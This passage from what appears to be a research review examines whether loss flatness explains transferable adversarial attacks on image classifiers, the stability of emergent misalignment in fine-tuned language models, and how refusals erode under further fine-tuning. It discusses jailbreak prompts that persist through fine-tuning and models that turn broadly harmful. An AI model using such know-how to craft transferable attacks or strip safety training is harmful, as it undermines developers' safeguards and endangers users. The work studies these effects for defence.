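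The first two terms add up to the attack's worst failure within a distance ρ of the image, so a flat neighborhood is useful only if the attack succeeds throughout it. D does not depend on how flat the image's neighborhood is, so even a perfectly flat input may fail if the targets differ greatly from the surrogates.

The bound suggests which factors might matter, but it does not give a usable prediction. An attacker who does not know the targets cannot compute D. The sampling error is also large because it grows with the number of values in an image. With 200 surrogates and a color image of 299 by 299 pixels, it is about 15 if ρ equals the permitted change to the image, while failure on the same scale cannot exceed 1. The theorem assumes that the surrogates are drawn independently, but the experiment used successive checkpoints from five training runs.

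Zheng and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 ImageNet-style images and 31 targets. Their surrogates were 40 checkpoints from each of five networks. The networks included convolutional and transformer-style designs, some trained normally and some trained to resist adversarial inputs. The average success rate was 46.2%, compared with 45.1% for the best earlier method. But the earlier methods used only five fixed surrogates, so removing parts of the new method and measuring the effect is a better test than this comparison.

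| Type of target | Success with full method | Without the flatness term | Without surrogates of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, normal training | 80.3% | 77.7% | 47.8% |
| Transformer-style, normal training | 42.6% | 36.3% | 35.2% |
| Convolutional, adversarial training | 24.9% | 24.1% | 23.7% |
| Transformer-style, adversarial training | 20.2% | 20.0% | 16.6% |

Having surrogates similar to the target mattered far more than flatness for normally trained convolutional targets, and about as much as flatness for normally trained transformer-style targets. Flatness made little difference for adversarially trained targets. The large drop for convolutional targets after removing a type of surrogate was probably not due to having fewer surrogates overall, because removing half of one type had little effect.

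### Similarity between surrogate and target

A simple calculation shows why similarity matters. If the attacker moves an image a short distance s along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

s · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where g is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the image, and θ is the angle between the two networks' gradients. Curvature does not appear. If the gradients are perpendicular, a small change that raises the surrogate's loss has almost no effect on the target, however flat either loss is. Curvature becomes important over longer distances because it determines how quickly the gradients change.

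*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* describes earlier theoretical work that derived a lower bound on transfer from the smoothness of the models and the similarity of their gradients. The 2022 results illustrate the role of similarity. Attacks built on the same averaged network succeeded 84.9% of the time against another ResNet-50 and 12.2% of the time against Inception v3. The surrogate's flatness cannot explain this difference, because the surrogate was the same in both cases.

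Researchers also disagree about whether flatter adversarial inputs transfer better. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) reports experiments in which they did, but acknowledges that the link lacked a theoretical explanation. Mingyuan Fan, Li and colleagues (2023) derived a different bound in *Transferability Bound Theory* and used it to challenge the belief that greater flatness improves transfer. Their conclusion is compatible with the bound by Zheng and colleagues, because lowering the sharpness term lowers an upper limit on failure but does not necessarily reduce actual failure.

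### Flat regions where the network is wrong

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, asked a related question: whether flat weights make a network harder to fool in the first place. They applied the equivalence between feature changes and weight changes to the last layer. Their measure of sharpness for one image is the upper bound on relative flatness that Opazo criticized:

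κ = ‖W‖² · ‖h‖² · Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

where W now contains the last layer's weights, h is the list of features entering that layer, and pₖ is the probability of class k.

For a change of length δ to the image, they derived the guarantee

rise in loss ≤ (δ²L²/2b²) · κ + δ³CmL⁶/(24b³)

where C is the number of classes, m is the number of features and b is the minimum length of the feature vector. L limits how much the features can change for a given change in the image. If κ is small, the first term is small, so a flat network has some protection close to the image.

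That protection is limited because the second term does not depend on flatness. Suppose there are 10 classes and 512 features, L and b are both 1, images are scaled to a length of at most 1, and the largest acceptable rise in loss is 0.1. Even if κ is zero, the guarantee covers only image changes up to a length of about 0.08. If L is 10, that limit falls to about 0.0008. A network whose early layers greatly amplify small changes can therefore be easy to fool even if its last layer is perfectly flat.

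The guarantee also assumes that the loss on the image has zero gradient with respect to the last layer's weights. Opazo's counterexample showed that this assumption can fail for individual examples even at a minimum of the training loss.

To test the role of sharpness, Walter and colleagues multiplied the last layer's weights in trained image networks by factors from 0.25 to 50. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, larger factors made the loss flatter and made it rise less under a weak attack. With a factor of 50, the loss on one example stayed almost constant, then rose abruptly. But if the last layer has no constant term, this scaling changes only the network's confidence, so it would still have misclassified the same images.

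A second experiment measured sharpness at each step of a stronger attack. Sharpness rose until the network was least certain of the class, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. The adversarial image had reached a flat region where the network confidently misclassified it. Walter and colleagues call this region the "Uncanny Valley".

The shape follows from the formula for κ. With two classes, the sum of pₖ(1 − pₖ) is 0.5 when both are equally likely, and about 0.02 whether the correct class has a probability of 0.99 or 0.01. So low sharpness around an input is not evidence that the network's answer is correct.

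### Language models and learned behaviors

These experiments all used image classifiers, and the input-space results do not carry over directly to language models. A pixel can change by a tiny amount, but a prompt can change only by whole tokens. Researchers can make small changes to the vectors that represent tokens inside a model, but most of the resulting vectors do not correspond to any text. Walter and colleagues also argue that the last layer largely determines curvature throughout the network, but they note that this does not hold for transformers, where attention can add its own curvature.

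The argument about flat neighborhoods in weight space applies more directly to fine-tuned versions of a model than to separately trained image networks, because the fine-tuned versions stay close to the original weights. Suppose a prompt gets past a released model's refusals, and other developers then fine-tune that model. Researchers could measure how steeply the loss on the harmful answer rises along the first fine-tuning updates, then check whether prompts with a flatter loss keep working through more fine-tuning. This test could help developers judge whether fine-tuning is likely to fix a known weakness.

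In adversarial transfer, an input crafted on a surrogate model also fools a target model whose weights stay the same. The attack succeeds because both networks already have a similar weakness. It would not show whether refusals persist, because a refusal persists when a model still refuses harmful requests after its own weights have changed. Adversarial transfer also differs from capability transfer, in which a model does well on tasks it was not trained on. A flat surrogate may produce inputs that fool many models, but we cannot tell from its flatness on ordinary data which of its behaviors would survive fine-tuning.

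## Comparing a stable and an unstable solution to the same task

Most comparisons so far used separately trained models, which differ in many ways besides flatness. Another approach is to find two behaviors that fit the same training data in the same model, measure how stable each is, and see which one persists through training. Research on emergent misalignment has produced such a pair.

### Emergent misalignment

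In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered that models fine-tuned on insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored", an effect called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice or risky financial advice has the same effect. Experts surveyed before the discovery failed to predict it.

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad answers only to medical questions (the narrow solution) or to all kinds of questions (the general solution). Both fit the medical data, so it is surprising that training arrives at the general one. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) investigates why this happens.

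The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. To get the narrow solution, they first tried adding good advice on other subjects, but this either left the model generally misaligned or stopped it from learning the bad medical advice. They then penalized changes in behavior outside medicine, using the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions on questions from other fields, such as finance.

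| Training data and method | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | About 60% | About 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1 to 12 with good advice on other subjects | Under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | Up to 65% | 0% |

With a weak penalty, the model could seem narrowly misaligned, but multiplying the fine-tuned weights by a larger factor brought out the general misalignment. A strong penalty prevented this.

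### Testing the stability of the two solutions

Soligo and colleagues made narrow and general versions of three adapters, which are small trainable additions to a frozen model. One was a steering vector, a list of 5,120 numbers added to the model's internal state at one layer. The other two were LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32. The rank is the number of independent directions an adapter can use.

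They added noise to each adapter by replacing its vector or matrix x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

where y is perpendicular to x. If y is as long as x, the noise turns the adapter without changing its length. At ε = 0.6, for example, the noisy adapter consists of 0.8 times the original plus 0.6 times y. At every noise level, the loss on the medical data rose faster for the narrow solution than for the general one.

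Soligo and colleagues also scaled each adapter up and down. The narrow solution usually needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's.

Finally, they removed the penalty from the narrow models and continued training on the medical data. The models became generally misaligned. Adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually made it narrow.

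### Is the general solution preferred because it is flatter?

These results fit the idea that training keeps flatter solutions, but they do not isolate the effect of flatness. The general solution also had a lower loss on the medical data, which could alone explain why training tends to produce it.

The penalty explains why the narrow solution was unstable. When training with the penalty settles, the gradients of the medical loss and the penalty cancel. Removing the penalty leaves only the medical gradient, so the weights start to move again, whether the surrounding landscape is flat or sharp. The general solution was trained without the penalty, so it did not have this source of instability.

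The noise test has a related problem. For small ε, the average rise in loss is about

(ε²/2) · [average of yᵀHy − gᵀx]

where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the medical loss. The first term is curvature. The second is zero at a minimum, but the narrow solution need not be at a minimum of the medical loss. If a longer adapter would lower that loss, gᵀx is negative, and the noise test counts part of the slope as sharpness.

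The larger norm also matters because the noise moves an adapter by about ε times its length. If the narrow adapter were 1.5 times as long as the general one, its loss would rise 2.25 times as much even with the same curvature. Scaling noise to the size of the weights is a reasonable answer to the rescaling objection, but later fine-tuning does not necessarily move a longer adapter farther.

The narrow solution may have a higher loss because it has to distinguish medical questions from others. Suppose the general solution always gives the bad answer in the training data a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. The narrow solution does the same for 19 questions in 20, but it misclassifies the other as non-medical and gives the bad answer a probability of 0.01, so its average loss is 0.33. Occasional mistakes like this could make the narrow solution worse on medical data, even though it would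 describe the data more accurately.

A fairer comparison would match the solutions by loss and norm, perhaps by stopping ordinary training early. The penalty might also be unnecessary, since Soligo and colleagues sometimes got a narrow solution without it by training repeatedly on very few examples, about 4 for the rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for the rank-32 adapter. But these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

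In a talk on the work, Soligo and colleagues acknowledged that their stability measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they had not tested whether the measures predict how models generalize. The local learning coefficient would provide some theoretical basis, but it most clearly favors one solution over another when both have the same loss, and these two solutions had different losses.

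Theory also does not guarantee that SGD tends toward flat solutions. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) analyzes a model with many perfect solutions, some arbitrarily sharp. SGD always ends at the same sharpness, which can be higher or lower than the sharpness ordinary gradient descent reaches, depending on how unevenly noise affects different parts of the labels.

Even if training did prefer the flatter solution, that might not be the one developers want. *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026) gives a small example in which a linear model can use either a feature that is reliably related to the answer or one whose relationship to the answer changes between datasets. The loss is 2.5 times as sharply curved along the reliable feature's weight, so a rule that chose the flatter direction would choose the unreliable feature. For squared error, this curvature is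 proportional to the feature's average squared size, regardless of how reliable the feature is.

### Flat on medical data, sharp on ordinary text

Soligo and colleagues also found that, for adapters of equal norm, the general solution changed the model's predictions on pretraining text more than the narrow one did, which shows why it matters which loss a researcher measures. They interpret the larger change as evidence that general misalignment is a more significant concept in that text.

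The change in predictions at a fixed norm can also serve as a measure of sharpness. For a small weight change Δ, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher matrix for the text being predicted. If two weight changes have the same norm, the one that changes the predictions more therefore lies in a direction of higher curvature. So the general solution was flatter on the medical data but lay in a sharper direction on ordinary text.

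If the original model is close to a minimum of the loss on ordinary text, moving it along a sharper direction also produces a larger gradient back toward the original. Later training on ordinary text might then remove general misalignment faster than narrow misalignment, even though the general solution withstood noise better. Soligo and colleagues did not test this, because they continued training on the same bad advice.

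### Searching for a better-aligned solution

If flatness determined which solution a model learned, changing the learning rate might change the solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. They used learning-rate schedules that lowered the rate smoothly, lowered it and then restarted, or raised and lowered it repeatedly.

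The comparison uses pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, which might indicate that it had found a different solution. The table gives the largest difference in alignment score within any such pair, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test questions | Largest difference with 24 questions | Largest difference with the full set |
|---|---|---|
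| General user questions (200 in the full set) | 9.9 | 4.1 |
| Questions about harmful subjects (320 in the full set) | 14.4 | 1.5 |

The apparent advantage of some runs mostly disappeared with more questions. Even the remaining differences may be partly chance, since each is the largest of many comparisons. Training loss predicted alignment better than the schedule did. Its correlation with the alignment score was 0.84 on the 320 questions about harmful subjects, so models that had learned the bad advice better tended to be more misaligned.

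This suggests that the general solution is easy to reach and that ordinary schedule changes don't prevent training from reaching it. But Zhang and colleagues did not measure sharpness, and they note that all the runs may have ended in the same minimum. If so, the experiment did not compare two solutions and can't show whether training favors a flatter one.

### How general is the general solution?

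The contrast between narrow and general solutions may also be too simple. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that misalignment weakens as questions become less like the training data. They used the original model's internal activations to measure how far each of 822 test questions was from the average training prompt. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, this distance had an average rank correlation of −0.73 with how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were.

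That figure is probably higher than it would be for individual questions, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model. But they found a similar pattern across many layers, and almost no correlation in the original models. The distance can be computed before fine-tuning, which is an advantage over most of the flatness measures.

Misalignment fell by an average of 52.5% when the training data presented the same harmful content as code instead of advice.

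Li and colleagues also questioned whether different datasets lead to the same general solution. Soligo and colleagues had computed a misalignment direction for each model, the average difference between its activations on misaligned and aligned answers. The directions from several datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8, and removing one model's direction from another model made the second model better aligned. In an Olmo model, Li and colleagues found that the directions for medical and financial advice were also similar (0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code had almost no similarity (−0.04).

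Removing a misalignment direction found in a different model could increase misalignment. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. A stability measurement on one dataset may therefore describe only one of several forms of broad misalignment.

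### Undoing misalignment and bringing it back

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models on misaligned answers for various lengths of time, then on benign ones, to test how long the misalignment would last. It fell back to its starting level within a few steps of benign training, regardless of how long the first stage had lasted. The general solution may be stable while training on bad advice continues, but benign training easily undid it.

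Huang and colleagues took checkpoints whose misalignment had returned to about its original level and trained them on the misaligned data again. Models that had trained on this data longer in the first stage became misaligned again faster, so some trace of the earlier misalignment remained, even though the difference had not shown in their behavior beforehand.

They explain both results without using curvature. Let a be the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, let pᵢ be the probability of each next token among aligned answers, and let qⱼ be the same for misaligned ones. In the simplest version of their theory, where the two kinds of answer use different tokens, the change in a is proportional to

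a(1 − a) · [(1 − a) Σqⱼ² − a Σpᵢ² + effect of the new data]

The sum Σpᵢ² is 1 if every aligned answer begins with the same token and 0.1 if ten openings are equally common. Suppose a is 0.9 and misaligned answers have ten equally common openings. Ignoring the effect of the new data, the bracket is −0.89 for a model that always refuses the same way and −0.08 for a model with ten equally common ways of refusing. The first model should therefore lose its refusals about eleven times as fast as the second.

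Huang and colleagues tested this prediction with four sets of safety examples, ranging from a single refusal template to answers in many styles. Models trained on less varied examples lost their safety faster, both on harmful data and on Alpaca's ordinary instructions. The researchers compared the models at equal levels of safety, so a lower starting point doesn't explain the difference. However, the datasets may have differed in other ways, such as the length of the answers. The researchers also could not measure the terms of their formula directly in models of this size.

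Because confidence alone flattens a loss, measuring the flatness of refusals could make the least varied safety training look the most durable when it is actually the least durable. A behavior loss should therefore include refusals worded differently from those in training.

Speed comparisons can also mislead if the answers in one dataset are longer than those in the other. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternately trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and further training on risky advice no longer misaligned it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again. They report that the rapid realignment also largely disappeared, but they don't say how many safe examples the model then needed.

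Answer length cannot explain why the narrow solution in the medical experiment became general, since the medical examples stayed the same when the penalty was removed. It also does not easily explain why longer earlier training made misalignment return faster, because Huang and colleagues used the same kind of data for each model they compared. But answer length could affect any comparison between how fast a model learns a behavior and how fast it unlearns it.

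### Curvature on the way back

More direct evidence that curvature affects persistence comes from *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, the study that fine-tuned Pythia-70M and then returned it to ordinary pretraining text. Let g and H be the gradient and Hessian of the loss on the fine-tuned behavior, and let h be the gradient of the loss on ordinary text. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate η, one step changes the loss on the fine-tuned behavior by about

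−η gᵀh + (η²/2) hᵀHh

If gᵀh is negative, the two gradients conflict, and training on ordinary text weakens the behavior directly. But the curvature term can weaken it even when the gradients do not conflict. Suppose h has length 1, the curvature along it is 50, and gᵀh is 0.5, so the gradients partly agree. At a learning rate of 0.1, the slope term lowers the loss by 0.05, but the curvature term raises it by 0.25. At a learning rate of 0.01, the slope term is larger, so the behavior improves slightly.

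In the experiments, curvature along this path grew steadily as the share of ordinary text in the fine-tuning data fell. The increase was specific to the direction in which training on ordinary text moved the weights. Measuring curvature in that direction fits the quadratic forgetting formula better than a noise test does. The result also supports the general claim that curvature can erase a behavior without an initial conflict, though it does not test the fourth-power law.

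The data mixture could have changed more than curvature. A model trained on a smaller share of ordinary text may also have fit the narrow task more closely or moved farther from its starting weights. Still, a developer could measure the same curvature before releasing a model, because the gradient on ordinary text is already available then.

### A direction set by training history

In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, Poppi and Lukas (2026) attribute the loss of safety to a model's training history. They argue that a long early phase of training has a dominant effect on a model's internal representations, while later safety training moves them only a short way. Further fine-tuning, even on harmless data, then tends to move them back along what Poppi and Lukas call the reversion direction.

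After the first fine-tuning update, the change in the model's representations had an average cosine of 0.43 with the reversion direction. By step 20 the cosine had risen to 0.65, so about 42% of the squared length of the change lay along this direction. Two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.016.

Poppi and Lukas compared their results with random directions spread evenly through activation space, an easy baseline to beat. A model's activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so two unrelated changes could overlap more than random directions do.

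Stronger evidence comes from an intervention that blocked movement along the reversion direction during fine-tuning. It reduced harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little effect on the new task. After 100 steps, the cosine with that direction was −0.21, compared with 0.65 without the intervention. If blocking had only removed movement in that direction, the cosine should have been near zero. The negative value suggests that the model ended up slightly farther from its earlier state, which may account for part of the benefit.

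Other experiments make it doubtful that one direction can protect safety in general. Poppi and Lukas do not claim that theirs is the only one. Ponkshe and colleagues found that prompts with different safety implications activate overlapping representations, so blocking a direction could also interfere with useful learning. Yang and colleagues found that penalizing movement along the alignment direction did not help, but they worked with weights instead of activations, which may explain the difference.

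The reversion direction is an alternative to flatness as a predictor, but both could matter. Training history could determine the direction in which fine-tuning tends to move a model, and curvature could determine how much that movement damages the learned behavior. To separate the two effects, researchers could give copies of one base model different safety training, choose versions that refuse equally often, and fine-tune them all on the same data. If the versions move equally far along the reversion direction but lose different amounts of safety, training history alone cannot explain the difference, and the next step would be to measure curvature along that path.
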